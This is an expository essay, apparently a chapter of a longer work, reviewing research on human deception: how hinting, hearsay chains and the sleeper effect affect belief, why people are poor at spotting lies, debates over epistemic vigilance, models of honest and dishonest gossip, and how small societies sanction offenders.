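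A speaker can also hint at a claim instead of stating it. In another version of the projector story, Adam says outright that Louis removed the projector, while Joe says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. Mazzarella and colleagues found that, over the four stories, 30 of 41 participants (73 per cent) preferred to trust the speaker who had only hinted, after both had misled them. In a repeat of the experiment, 35 of 50 (70 per cent) did. Participants were not reliably less likely to punish the speaker who hinted, so hinting protected his credibility more than it protected him from punishment.

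Those figures include only participants who agreed that the speaker had meant what he hinted, so these participants were not excusing him for a misunderstanding. But hints often fail. In the first experiment, 130 of the 210 people who read a story containing a hint either denied that the speaker had meant it or weren't sure.

People can't always believably deny what they hinted. Suppose Mary fears that her husband is having an affair, and her friend Susy says she saw him at the cinema with a woman. Susy knew the woman was his sister. She can say without contradicting herself that she never mentioned an affair, but Mary is unlikely to believe that she didn't mean to suggest one.

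### When the claim outlasts its source

People sometimes doubt a message because of where it came from, and then find it more convincing weeks later. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people still remember the message but no longer connect it with their reason for doubting it. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues reported the effect in early research on persuasion, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper effect*, later studies did not find that it generally happens.

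*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available studies and found that persuasion grew over time only when both the arguments and the initial reason for doubting them were strong. The increase was larger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. A weak argument from a known liar should therefore do little delayed harm, but a strong argument is more dangerous, especially if the audience learns only afterwards that the speaker was unreliable. Careful listeners are also susceptible, perhaps because thinking hard about an argument makes it easier to remember.

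Hearers can also lose track of how sure a speaker was at first. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how this used to happen in criminal cases. A witness hesitantly picked someone out of a line-up, and the officer told her she had clearly made the right choice. She was more confident the next time anyone asked, and certain by the trial. She was being honest, but the jury had no way of knowing she had once been unsure.

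### Chains of tellers

Much of what people hear has passed through several speakers. Suppose an eyewitness tells Ann, Ann tells Ben, Ben tells Carol, and Carol tells you. Each of the four tellers has a 90 per cent chance of getting the story right, given what she or he saw or heard. If their errors are independent, the chance that the story reaches you intact is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

After seven such tellers it falls to 48 per cent. These figures are not the probability that the event took place, since a garbled story may still happen to be true. They still show why Sperber and colleagues hold that confidence in the original source should fall as the chain gets longer, even when everyone along it had good reason to trust the previous teller. But you would have to know how long the chain was, and Carol may not know that herself.

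Hearing the same claim from several people can restore confidence, but only if they reached it independently. Suppose you have no view on a yes-or-no question, and you ask three people who are each right 90 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and all say yes, the odds in favour of yes are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If two of them are repeating the third, the odds are only 9 to 1. You hear "yes" three times in both cases, so you can tell them apart only by finding out where each person got the answer.

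Sperber and colleagues suspect that people notice this problem when it is obvious, as it often is face to face, and miss it when a claim spreads through a whole population. They offer no experiment to support this. They also point to claims that people accept and repeat simply because others do. Someone who passes on such a claim is often vouching only that it is the accepted view, and if it proves false, he can say that everybody thought so. Marsili notes that social media users have a similar excuse, because they can insist that a repost is not an endorsement.

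Errors in source monitoring make the problem worse. Mahr and Csibra discuss the misinformation effect, in which witnesses pick up false details after an event and later remember having seen them. Someone who hears from another witness that the getaway car was blue may come to remember seeing a blue car, and sincerely tell the police so. The police then appear to have two eyewitnesses to the car's colour when they have only one, and if the first witness lied, an honest person is now supporting the lie.

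## If people are poor at spotting lies, what keeps speakers honest?

Even hearers who remember who told them something have to find out that it was a lie before they can hold the speaker to account, and people are bad at spotting lies as they hear them. In hundreds of experiments, people have watched, heard or read statements by strangers and judged straight away which ones were lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled this research in 2006, covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would give (Sánchez and Masip, 2020, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*). They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, so their small margin over chance came from believing honest people.

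Professionals are little better than other people at spotting lies. Science News' *Deception Detection* puts accuracy at about 55 per cent for both students and police officers, and the psychologist Chris Street notes that training improves it only modestly.

People are poor at spotting lies partly because liars don't behave very differently from honest people. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. Michaelian cites a review of 46 studies that tested this belief. Liars looked away more in five, honest speakers looked away more in six, and the other 35 found no difference. People don't consistently apply the belief when they judge speakers, either. Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, reports a correlation of only −0.15 between a speaker's eye contact and whether judges think he is lying. Judges seem to rely more on whether the speaker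 comes across as incompetent, which has a correlation of 0.59 with their judgments, according to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011).

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks that judges beat chance only because a few people lie so badly that nearly everyone catches them, and that judges can only guess about the rest. He compares the experiments to a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which students average 55. That average could mean that each student knows a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest, or that ten questions are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other ninety so hard that everyone guesses. The second explanation is more likely if the students' scores hardly differ. Judges' scores also differ little, whereas speakers differ a lot in how honest they seem.

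These experiments differ from ordinary life because the judges don't know the speakers and can't question them. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objects that a skill may work in one setting and fail in another. She imagines a teenager, Ella, whose friends seldom lie and look guilty when they do. Ella can spot their lies, but not those of the practised liars at her next school. Grodniewicz, in *Effective filtering*, replies that studies of couples, friends, and parents and children come close to the test Fricker wants. Many found that people were worse at judging those close to them than at judging strangers, though more confident. Others found that they were slightly better, but never more than 65 per cent accurate.

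Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suggest that people may detect lies unconsciously even when their stated verdicts are poor. That might make a hearer uneasy about a speaker, but it would hardly give her grounds to accuse him.

### How lies come to light

Outside the laboratory, listeners have more time and more evidence. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how. The students had typically discovered the lie long after hearing it. They had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or the liar's confession, or had noticed that the lie conflicted with something they knew.

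Sánchez and Masip asked 70 college students how they believed people can detect lies, and then how they themselves had done so. The table shows the answers of the 26 students who described one particular lie in reply to the second question.

| Share of students who mentioned | How people can detect lies | How they detected one lie |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's behaviour, including his words | 100% | 81% |
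| Any information from outside his behaviour | 19% | 73% |
| Evidence | 4% | 46% |
| A confession | 4% | 42% |
| Information from a third person | 12% | 23% |
| A conflict with what they knew | 4% | 23% |

Students could mention several things, so the shares overlap. They rarely mentioned evidence or confessions when describing their general beliefs, but often did when recalling their own experience. They still mentioned behaviour most often, unlike participants in earlier studies. The order of the questions may have contributed, since everyone had just listed supposed signs of lying. In *How People Really Suspect Lies*, Masip and Sánchez (2019) re-analysed another team's data and found that behaviour matters more in arousing suspicion than in establishing that someone lied. None of these studies can provide evidence about lies that nobody discovered.

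A suspicious hearer also has reason to wait before accusing a speaker of lying. As ten Brinke and colleagues point out, an immediate accusation may damage the accuser's own reputation, especially if it turns out to be wrong.

### Why people assume honesty

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people presume others are honest until something prompts them to wonder. The presumption makes conversation efficient, and Levine considers it sensible because most communication is honest. A listener may abandon it if she sees a motive for lying, if the speaker seems shifty, if his story is inconsistent or doesn't fit the facts, or if somebody warns her about him. She then looks for evidence but doesn't become good at reading his face, and she usually learns the truth later, if at all.

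The presumption of honesty works well when lies are rare. If nine statements in ten are honest, a hearer who classified truths and lies as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's judges would be right about 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47 ≈ 60 per cent of the time. A hearer who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time, although she would miss every lie. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of believing everything, because judges who know they are in an experiment on lying probably doubt more truths than they would in everyday life.

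Surveys suggest that lies are rare. Grodniewicz cites research from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in which people reported telling one or two lies a day on average, most of them white lies such as exaggerated compliments. A few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so the average is a poor guide to how often a typical person lies. If nine people tell no lies and one tells 15, the average is 1.5. The survey figures are self-reported, and nobody has counted how many honest statements the same people make in a day.

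If a few people tell most of the lies, knowing who they are helps a listener more than being slightly better at reading faces.

### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers?

Michaelian and Sperber disagree about why lies are rare. Michaelian accepts that people watch for deception, but argues that Sperber and his colleagues have little evidence that people succeed in detecting it. In the experiments with children, for instance, the researchers either told the children which puppet was a liar or let them see it make mistakes, so no child had to discover a liar unaided. Michaelian concludes that if hearers catch so few lies and communication survives anyway, speakers must be mostly honest to begin with, and vigilance makes only a minor contribution.

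Michaelian explains this honesty by the disadvantages of lying. People stop listening to a known liar, but many claims are hard to check and people often forget who made them, so he doesn't think social penalties are enough. Most people also feel bad about lying because they have absorbed the rule against it since childhood. He gives most weight to mental effort, because a liar has to invent a coherent story, hold back the truth, and monitor both his own behaviour and his hearer's reaction. He cites experiments in which lies became easier to detect when researchers gave the liars more to think about. This argument seems stronger for elaborate stories than for short answers, since someone who falsely says "yes" when asked whether he locked the door has very little to invent.

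Sperber argues that speakers stay honest largely because listeners are vigilant. When nearly everyone is watchful, a lie is less likely to succeed at the time and more likely to harm the liar's reputation later. Grodniewicz sides with him by distinguishing vigilance's effect on hearers from its effect on speakers. Vigilance doesn't reliably stop a particular hearer from believing a particular lie, but some hearers eventually catch some lies, and the risk of being caught makes speakers more honest with everyone.

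Part of this dispute is about the word "vigilance". Michaelian agrees that evidence and other people often expose lies afterwards, but he calls this normal sensitivity to evidence and reserves "vigilance" for detecting lies as they are told. Sperber himself had doubted in 2001 that concern for reputation could keep speakers honest, arguing that a lie may be more believable than the truth, that hearers sometimes value loyalty above accuracy, and that they may have nobody else to ask. Michaelian thinks Sperber overestimated how often such cases arise.

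Sperber's reply is at least arithmetically possible. What matters for deterrence is whether a lie ever comes to light, not just whether the hearer spots it immediately. Take the trader with the lame animal again, who gains 10 and stands to lose 2 with each of 60 villagers. If there were only a 2 per cent chance that the buyer would see through him during the sale, and no later risk, his expected loss would be 0.02 × 60 × 2 = 2.4, and lying would pay. Now add a 10 per cent chance that, if she believes him, the limp gives him away during the following week. The total chance of exposure becomes

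1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118

and the expected loss rises to about 14.2. Lying no longer pays, even though the buyer is no better at reading the trader's face. The result depends on her remembering what he said and telling the village.

Listeners can also make lying less effective without detecting any particular lie, by putting less trust in speakers who have an obvious motive to lie. Oktar (2025) cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

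### Conscience and shared interests

People often stay honest even when nobody could prove they had lied, so fear of exposure cannot be the whole explanation. Johannes Abeler and colleagues combined data from 429 experiments, which had more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives that amount of money. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

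Grodniewicz takes this as support for Sperber, since people would have little reason to care about appearing honest if nobody judged them. But the desire to be honest supports Michaelian just as well. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) may reconcile the two. It proposes that unselfish honesty reveals preferences that evolved because they convinced vigilant partners that a person was worth cooperating with. If so, conscience keeps people honest today, but vigilance helped to produce that conscience. The die-rolling experiments can't test this hypothesis because it is about the distant past.

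Shared interests also help keep speakers honest. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions online, one after the other. Competition within a pair encouraged dishonest advice and made advice less influential. People may therefore be less honest with a rival than with a partner, and hearers seem to expect this.

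To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to keep the temptation to lie constant and vary the chance that lies are discovered. If Sperber is right, lying should become more common as speakers learn that nobody can check their claims or warn others. If Michaelian is right, most people should stay honest, because lying would still take effort and feel wrong. Researchers could also make lying easier by having some speakers rehearse a false story beforehand. Michaelian's account predicts that these speakers would lie more even if the chance of discovery stayed the same, while Sperber's gives no reason to expect a difference.

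A short experiment would probably favour Michaelian, because the participants would bring habits they had formed among people who do check. Comparing trades or communities where the chance of discovery has differed for a generation would be more informative. Political commentary provides some evidence of what happens when few people check. Grodniewicz discusses research by Philip Tetlock suggesting that the most vocal and popular political experts are often unreliable on matters of fact, and that hardly anyone goes back to check their predictions. But these experts may be sincere, so their poor record shows that reputation can fail to penalize error, not that it fails to deter lies.

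Shieber raises a different problem for Sperber. He accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks the truth. If hearers distrust the wrong people, an honest speaker may lose as much as a liar and so gain nothing by being honest. Later evidence helps because a buyer can see that an animal limps, whatever he thought of the trader who sold it.

### Leaving detection to the group

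Philosophers also disagree about whether people should respond to deception by becoming more suspicious. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, thinks they usually should not. He discusses a neuroscientist who announced on Twitter in July 2020 that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of Covid-19 after her university made her teach in person. The neuroscientist later admitted that she had invented the professor. Michael Eisen, a geneticist who had believed the professor was real, said afterwards that "we should have known".

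Levy disagrees. The professor's account used stock photographs and asked for donations through the neuroscientist's payment account. These look like warning signs in hindsight, but a real professor hiding her identity might have done the same.

Levy accepts that people are much worse at detecting deception than they think, but he holds that their unconscious monitoring usually works well enough to prevent exploitation. He objects to deliberate suspicion. Most evidence about a person's honesty is ambiguous, so anyone who looks for signs of deceit will find them, and each sign makes the next look more sinister. When frauds are rare, most of the people suspected will be honest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 speakers are frauds, and a stricter test flags 60 per cent of the frauds and 10 per cent of the honest speakers. It catches 12 frauds and wrongly accuses 98 people. Levy adds that suspicion would fall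 heavily on members of groups that are already believed too little.

He therefore recommends trusting by default within networks that work well, until there is a sign of deception. In such networks, many people and institutions already have ways of detecting fraud. His other example is a set of hoax papers that three authors sent to academic journals. Reviewers had accepted seven of the 20 papers by the time one of the journals and several reporters tried to confirm an author's identity. These checks forced the hoaxers to stop early.

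Both deceptions were discovered, so they can't show how many others go undetected. Levy infers from the survival of academic networks that detection works, but a network could survive a good deal of undetected fraud. He accepts that his advice holds only while fraud remains rare.

Despite their differences, Michaelian and Sperber accept that lies are often discovered later. Discovery then depends largely on later evidence and on people other than the original hearer. Michaelian suggests that this may have worked better when people lived in small groups. People now deal with far more strangers, often only once, and some liars need very few believers. Levy notes that email scams can pay even when almost everyone distrusts them, because sending millions of messages costs almost nothing. A buyer who discovers a limp after the trader has left for good has no chance to refuse him further business,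 but she can still warn people in the next village.

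## How does word of a liar spread, and how accurate is it?

If the buyer of the lame animal tells people in the next village about the trader, they can learn what he is like without losing money as she did. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* describes gossip as a quicker and safer alternative to first-hand knowledge, which takes time to acquire and leaves people open to exploitation in the meantime. People can also learn about strangers through gossip, so a village may know a trader's record before he arrives.

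But the villagers haven't seen the animal limp. They have only the buyer's word, and she might sell animals herself and want to get rid of a competitor. They have to decide whether to believe her, just as she had to decide whether to believe the seller.

### What is gossip for?

Anthropologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether gossip serves the group or the individual. Max Gluckman argued in 1963 that gossip holds a community together by preserving shared morals and keeping rival cliques and ambitious individuals in check. Robert Paine argued in 1967 that individuals use gossip to manage information for their own benefit. Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, cites evidence for both views. In support of Gluckman, Californian ranchers enforced their group's norms through gossip, and people strongly disapprove of gossip that serves only the gossiper.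 In support of Paine, students were especially likely to pass on bad news about high-status people, such as professors, and good news about their friends.

Both anthropologists could be right, since Paine was explaining why a person gossips and Gluckman was explaining what gossip does for the group. A jealous neighbour who exposes a real cheat still helps the village. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner estimates that competition and jealousy prompted about 30 per cent of gossip among the Ju/'hoansi, a Bushman people of southern Africa. She suggests that this may be why their gossip sessions did little to change people's behaviour. Her estimate covers only motives, so we can't infer from it how much of the gossip was false.

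The psychologist Robin Dunbar proposed that gossip began as a way to bond. Monkeys and apes maintain their relationships by grooming each other, which takes a lot of time. As human groups grew, Dunbar argues, language took over this role because talking let people keep up with more companions than grooming did. If he is right, people should gossip even when there is no one they need to warn others about.

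None of this fully explains why the buyer would warn strangers, since doing so, like retaliating, has a downside for her and mostly benefits other people. Xinyue Pan and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024, based on a computer simulation. Once gossip circulates, people do better if they take reputations into account, and they then have a reason to protect their own. They behave better towards people who gossip, which gives gossipers an advantage, and gossiping spreads. On this account, the buyer benefits because the next trader knows she gossips and treats her better. The simulation makes this explanation plausible, but it can't establish that gossip evolved this way.

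### What do people gossip about?

Megan Robbins and Alex Karan studied gossip by having 467 people wear portable devices that recorded snippets of their conversation over two to five days (Jordan Times, *People gossip 52 minutes a day. But it is not all bad*). Participants gossiped for an average of 52 minutes a day, or nearly 14 per cent of their conversation, according to Sanford's *Do Tell!*. About 75 per cent of the gossip was neutral, 15 per cent was negative and 9 per cent was positive. Most of it was about people the speakers knew, with 3,292 instances about acquaintances and 369 about celebrities (Medical Xpress, 2019).

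In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) texted 309 people in the Netherlands four times a day for ten days to ask about the last time they had told or heard something about an absent person. The participants reported 5,284 pieces of gossip and rated 35.9 per cent negative, 32.6 per cent positive and 31.5 per cent neutral.

The share of neutral gossip is much smaller than in the recordings, partly because participants rated each item on a seven-point scale and only the exact midpoint counted as neutral. People may also forget bland remarks that a recorder picks up. Still, most gossip in both studies was not malicious. Only 14.8 per cent of the Dutch reports were about someone breaking a social norm or rule, and lying is just one way of doing that.

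These warnings don't reach everyone equally. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants valued their relationship with their gossip partner at 71 on average, and with the person they were discussing at 48. When the gossip was about a broken norm, they valued the target even less and thought their gossip partner did too. Dores Cruz and colleagues suggest that people choose their audience this way to avoid retaliation. This choice also means that a liar's friends may be the last to hear about him, and that he may get no chance to answer a false charge.

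About three-quarters of the gossip came from first-hand experience, so most of it had not passed through many people. People who received gossip judged 63 per cent of it "definitely true", but the researchers could not check whether it was, and participants may have been reluctant to report gossip they knew to be false. The study therefore measures how much people believe gossip rather than how accurate it is.

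### Gossip compared with direct observation

Researchers can measure the accuracy of gossip in a laboratory, where they know what the person being gossiped about did. Ralf Sommerfeld and three colleagues did this in 2007 with 126 biology students, who played a computer game anonymously in 14 groups of nine. In each round, a player could give up €1.25 so that another player received €2. The recipient could never repay the giver, so givers could profit only by earning a good reputation. Players then saw six decisions by someone they had not played with and described that person in a comment of up to 50 characters. Other players later had to decide whether to help that person, sometimes with only the comment as information.

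Players wrote more favourable comments about more generous people, and readers were more likely to help someone when they thought the comment was favourable. But much of the information was lost. When players saw someone's six decisions directly, each additional generous decision raised the share who helped by 8.6 percentage points. When they saw only a comment, the increase was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Sommerfeld describes this as a dampening effect. Very generous players received less help than they would have if others had seen their decisions, and very mean players received more.

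Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, ran a similar game with 132 students and found that several comments worked better than one. This time a single comment guided players about as well as direct observation. With three comments by different people, each additional generous decision raised helping by 13.5 points, compared with 9.8 for a single comment.

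The 2007 experiment also tested whether gossip could mislead people who already had the facts. Players saw all six of another person's decisions together with a comment the researchers had written in advance, such as "generous player!" or "nasty miser". The researchers told them the comment was about those same decisions, so it gave them no new facts. Without a comment, 62 per cent of players helped, compared with 75 per cent with a favourable comment and 50 per cent with an unfavourable one. Forty-four per cent of players made different decisions in the two rounds with comments, and most of these followed the comment.

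Sommerfeld thinks people are so used to relying on hearsay that they do so even when they don't need to. Or the comments may have helped players interpret an ambiguous record. Someone who has been generous three times out of six could seem kind or mean, and players who read "nasty miser" would settle on mean. Under either explanation, a gossiper can damage someone's reputation without misstating any facts.

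Sommerfeld and colleagues conclude that false gossip has little power as long as it is in the minority. In the follow-up experiment, players saw different mixtures of favourable and unfavourable comments, and they generally went along with the majority. If villagers have already heard from three buyers whom a trader cheated, praise from the trader's friend will probably achieve little, but it could do more harm in a village where nobody else has mentioned the trader.

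### When do gossipers gain by lying?

The students had little reason to lie, since they wrote about anonymous players they never dealt with. In ordinary life, gossipers often care what happens to the people they are talking to and about. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, built a mathematical model of how this affects their honesty. It gives the gossiper a stake in each of the other two people. The stake is positive if he does better when that person does well, as with a friend or relative, and negative if he does worse, as with a rival. The gossiper's outcome is

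G = (stake in hearer × hearer's gain) + (stake in target × target's gain)

He tells the truth if that gives him a higher G than lying would.

Suppose Anna is deciding whether to help Tom with his harvest. If she helps, she loses 2 and Tom gains 5. She wants to help only if Tom helps others, so she asks Ben, who knows whether he does. Ben's stake in Anna is 0.5. If his stake in Tom is 0.1, Anna's help would change Ben's outcome by 0.5 × (−2) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, so he wants her to refuse. If his stake in Tom is 0.3, the change is +0.5, so he wants her to help.

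| | Tom helps others | Tom never helps others |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's stake in Tom is 0.1 | Ben lies and calls Tom selfish | Ben truthfully calls Tom selfish |
| Ben's stake in Tom is 0.3 | Ben truthfully calls Tom helpful | Ben lies and calls Tom helpful |

In each row, Ben gives the same answer whatever Tom is like. He is honest only when the truth happens to suit him. If Anna knew his stakes, she would learn nothing about Tom from his answer.

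Gossip can be more reliable when the truth affects what the hearer gains. A true warning about a liar helps the hearer and harms the liar. Wu and colleagues find that in such a case a gossiper who wishes the hearer well and the target ill should always tell the truth, however large or small the gains, while one who wishes the hearer ill and the target well should always lie. A gossiper who likes both, or neither, has to weigh one person's gain against the other's loss.

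The Dutch participants mostly discussed wrongdoing with people they valued more than the wrongdoer. This favours true warnings, but it can also tempt people to invent offences. If the buyer's rival is an honest trader, telling the truth would help both the rival and the buyer's friend, who needs someone to trade with. The buyer gains by lying if she cares more about harming her rival than about helping her friend.

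In the model, hearers believe all the gossip they receive, and gossipers face no penalty if their lies come to light. Wu and colleagues also note that people may follow a norm of honesty even when lying would benefit them. They found few studies that could test their predictions, but the results of those few fit the model. In one of them, from 2020, people were more likely to pass false gossip to members of another group when the truth would have helped them.

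### How do hearers judge gossip?

If gossipers sometimes gain by lying, hearers should look for signs that a story is false. *Psychological Adaptations for Assessing Gossip Veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) tested several possible signs. In the main scenario, a colleague says she saw Cathy, another employee, making advances to the company president at an office party. Participants rated how likely this was to be true. In another, an office worker says a coworker has been arrested for shoplifting. The researchers varied one detail at a time and compared the average ratings.

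| Change to the story | Belief without it | Belief with it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people say they saw it, instead of one | 4.81 | 6.97 | 1–9 |
| A second person saw it too, instead of repeating the first person's story | 4.82 | 6.26 | 1–10 |
| Cathy or the president was being friendly to everyone | 5.09 | 4.71 | 1–9 |
| The gossiper and the target are competing for a job | 5.76 | 4.86 | 1–10 |

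When the second witness was a close friend of the first, belief was in between, at 5.55. This makes sense because friends may back each other up. The result also supports Sperber and colleagues' suspicion that people notice when sources aren't independent, at least when the connection is obvious.

Simply repeating a claim had much less effect. Hess and Hagen showed 187 students statements about celebrities, and the students had read half of these statements about ten minutes earlier. On a scale from 8 to 80, the total truth rating for eight repeated statements was only 1.47 points higher than for eight new ones. The effect came from students who found the gossip uninteresting.

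Most participants in these experiments were students, who read short stories in which the important details were hard to miss. People seem to use the same clues less in everyday life. Dores Cruz and colleagues found that the number of people who had passed on a piece of gossip made no difference to whether participants believed it. A conflict of interest between the gossiper and the target reduced belief only slightly. One reason may be that participants already believed nearly everything they heard. They rated their belief at 6.37 out of 7 on average, so another source could hardly increase it.

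People may also ignore doubts about a gossiper's character. In some rounds of the 2007 experiment, players read gossip about a possible recipient along with a comment on the person who had written it. Calling the writer generous or uncooperative made no reliable difference to whether players helped the recipient. Players may have found the extra information too much to remember, or thought that a stingy person could still be truthful. A warning about the gossiper's honesty might have had more effect.

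### How much false gossip can a group withstand?

Gossip can be useful even when it is imperfect. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated groups whose members could contribute to a common fund or take a share without contributing. Members chose some of their partners using their own experience and what others had told them. Cooperation died out when there was little gossip, but when there was enough, cooperators found each other and avoided the cheats.

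The researchers then introduced errors into the gossip. When hearers sometimes mistook cooperators for cheats, cooperation survived even high error rates. In groups of four, it held up until hearers mistook almost half of the favourable reports for unfavourable ones. Cooperation suffered more when hearers mistook cheats for cooperators, because the cheats got into new groups and exploited them. It suffered most when hearers made both kinds of error.

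So clearing a guilty person is worse for the group than blaming an innocent one, although the innocent person would disagree. The simulation measures how many people cooperate, so wrongly excluding a cooperator registers as a loss only if cooperation falls. Giardini and Vilone also found that ignoring gossip from people with bad reputations was a mistake, since cheats could have useful information about others.

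All of these errors were random, but people lie for a reason. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, object that many models of reputation simply assume honest reports. In their model, strategic deception can make cooperation collapse. A random error rate stays the same, but people copy lies that benefit the liar. A village might manage well enough if one report in ten is mistaken, but if people who lie about their rivals prosper, three reports in ten may soon be false.

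Számadó and his co-authors don't think experiments such as Sommerfeld's contradict their argument. Most experiments use simple games, and in many of them participants know only that someone might gossip about them. These experiments show that the prospect of gossip makes people more generous, but they don't test what happens when gossipers can profit by lying.

### Why reputations can lose touch with the facts

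In a small group, people who know someone can correct false gossip about him. Sperber and colleagues argue that a person's actual behaviour can shape his reputation when many members of the group have dealt with him and can compare their opinions freely. In a large population, most people who repeat an opinion about someone have no experience with him to check it against.

Suppose 45 people have traded with a man. In a village of 60, anyone who hears that he is a cheat and asks ten neighbours about him is practically certain to find someone who has dealt with him. In a town of 6,000, if the 45 are scattered at random, the chance is only about 7 per cent. Neighbours who haven't dealt with him may still have an opinion of him, but they got it from someone else. His customers therefore have much less influence on what people think of him in the town, even if he is just as honest there.

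A stranger to the town may still have no better evidence than this general opinion. A reputation, like other claims that people repeat because everyone else does, can outlast any memory of how it began. An undeserved good reputation protects a liar because people who have just met him trust him from the start, and anyone who complains about him seems to be contradicting everybody.

Reputations may also become more extreme as they spread. Sperber and colleagues think some religious leaders, gurus and intellectuals acquire reputations far above any opinion people would form from their own experience. They cite no experiment on this, and in Sommerfeld's first experiment gossip made people's responses less extreme. But each comment in that experiment passed directly from one writer to one reader. A reputation that thousands of people repeat may still become more extreme, especially if people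 pass on the more dramatic versions.

An inflated reputation can even weaken the checks that hearers make on the claim itself. When a revered teacher contradicts what his followers believe, they would normally reject the statement, but that would mean questioning his authority, which they may trust more than any source they have tested themselves. Sperber and colleagues suggest that followers often assume instead that the statement has a deeper meaning, and leave it to the teacher or his authorized interpreters to explain. The teacher then loses no authority by saying something false, because his followers conclude that they haven't understood him.

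## What happens to people who are caught lying?

Once word of the lame animal has spread, the villagers can laugh at the trader, shout at him, stop buying from him, demand compensation or drive him away. Their choice determines how much a liar loses with each person who hears about the lie, which is c in the deterrence condition. Anthropologists have recorded a good deal about how small communities treat people who break norms, but they have rarely counted lies separately, so the field evidence is mostly about offenders in general. The clearest evidence about liars comes from experiments.

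### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

For *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) analysed notes she had taken on 308 conversations in Botswana in 1974 and Namibia in 1996 and 1997. She worked in villages of 20 to 40 people and wrote down even trivial talk when more than three people were present. People praised or criticized someone's behaviour in 193 of the conversations, and 171 of those contained criticism. Wiessner thinks praise was rare because it can set one person above the rest, which threatens a society that values equality.

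People mocked, teased or mimicked the offender in 22 per cent of the critical conversations, complained openly in 41 per cent and criticized harshly in 35 per cent. In the other 2 per cent, violence accompanied the criticism. The offender was present or within earshot in 69 per cent of cases. People who criticized harshly were unlikely to share food with the offender until they had calmed down. When villagers accused one respected leader of acting like a big shot and failing to share meat, he listened in silence. He later remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave the meat away.

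Wiessner followed what happened over the next days, weeks or months. The table compares complaints by individuals with criticism by groups of three or more.

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| The offender heard the message but did not visibly respond | 27 | 39 |
| Opinion in the group turned against the offender | 0 | 44 |
| The offender put things right, or considered it | 4 | 18 |
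| Others told the critic to stop the slander | 4 | 8 |
| The offender defended himself or herself | 6 | 2 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| People refused to share or deal with the offender | 0 | 5 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 128 |

A person who complained alone usually got no visible response. Wiessner estimates that only a third of the complaints met with silence changed the behaviour of the person criticised. Groups that complained together had more success, but even they rarely ostracised anyone.

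Wiessner's list of offences does not include lying. The most frequent were neglecting relatives (18 per cent) and being stingy, greedy or lazy (14 per cent). Others included boasting, drunkenness and disputes over land. Some of these offences involved deception. Stinginess included hiding food from the rest of the camp, and people criticised one ageing village leader for months, dwelling on the tea and sugar he was secretly consuming.

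False accusations come closest to lies. The Ju/'hoansi attributed 6 per cent of criticisms to pure jealousy. Typically, someone accused a better-off neighbour of greed or showing off, and others eventually told the accuser that she was just jealous and should be quiet. Some accusers may have believed their own charges, so these were not necessarily all lies. Still, the cases suggest that accusing someone unfairly is risky in a camp where everyone can see what the accused owns and gives away.

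Wiessner writes that criticism among the Ju/'hoansi left a person's reputation intact unless the deed was atrocious, and that news of it seldom reached other camps unless it concerned sex, violence or something entertaining. Even serious offenders could return. One of the best hunters in the area went into voluntary exile in nearby hills after people came to believe he had committed incest, but by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again. If the Ju/'hoansi treat liars the same way, a liar faces a few unpleasant evenings of criticism in front of a few dozen people, and most of them will forgive him.

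### Exclusion and killing

Some communities even kill members for offences. *The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm, 2014) surveyed records of 50 hunter-gatherer societies of a kind Boehm thinks was typical before farming. In 24 of them, ethnographers had reported that the group killed a member for an offence. Of the 45 reports, 21 concerned people who intimidated the group, for instance through sorcery or repeated murder. One concerned theft, one cheating in the sharing of meat, and two the betrayal of the group to outsiders. No report lists lying as the offence, though seven list no offence.

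Boehm looked at milder punishments, such as shaming and ostracism, in ten of these societies. All ten punished theft, but only about half punished lying and cheating. He concludes that groups act together mainly against bullies and secondarily against thieves, and mostly leave individuals to protect themselves from cheats by avoiding them. This is the most direct comparison of liars with other offenders in the field evidence, but it covers only ten societies. Ethnographers may also have left out some punishments of liars, so the true share could be higher than half.

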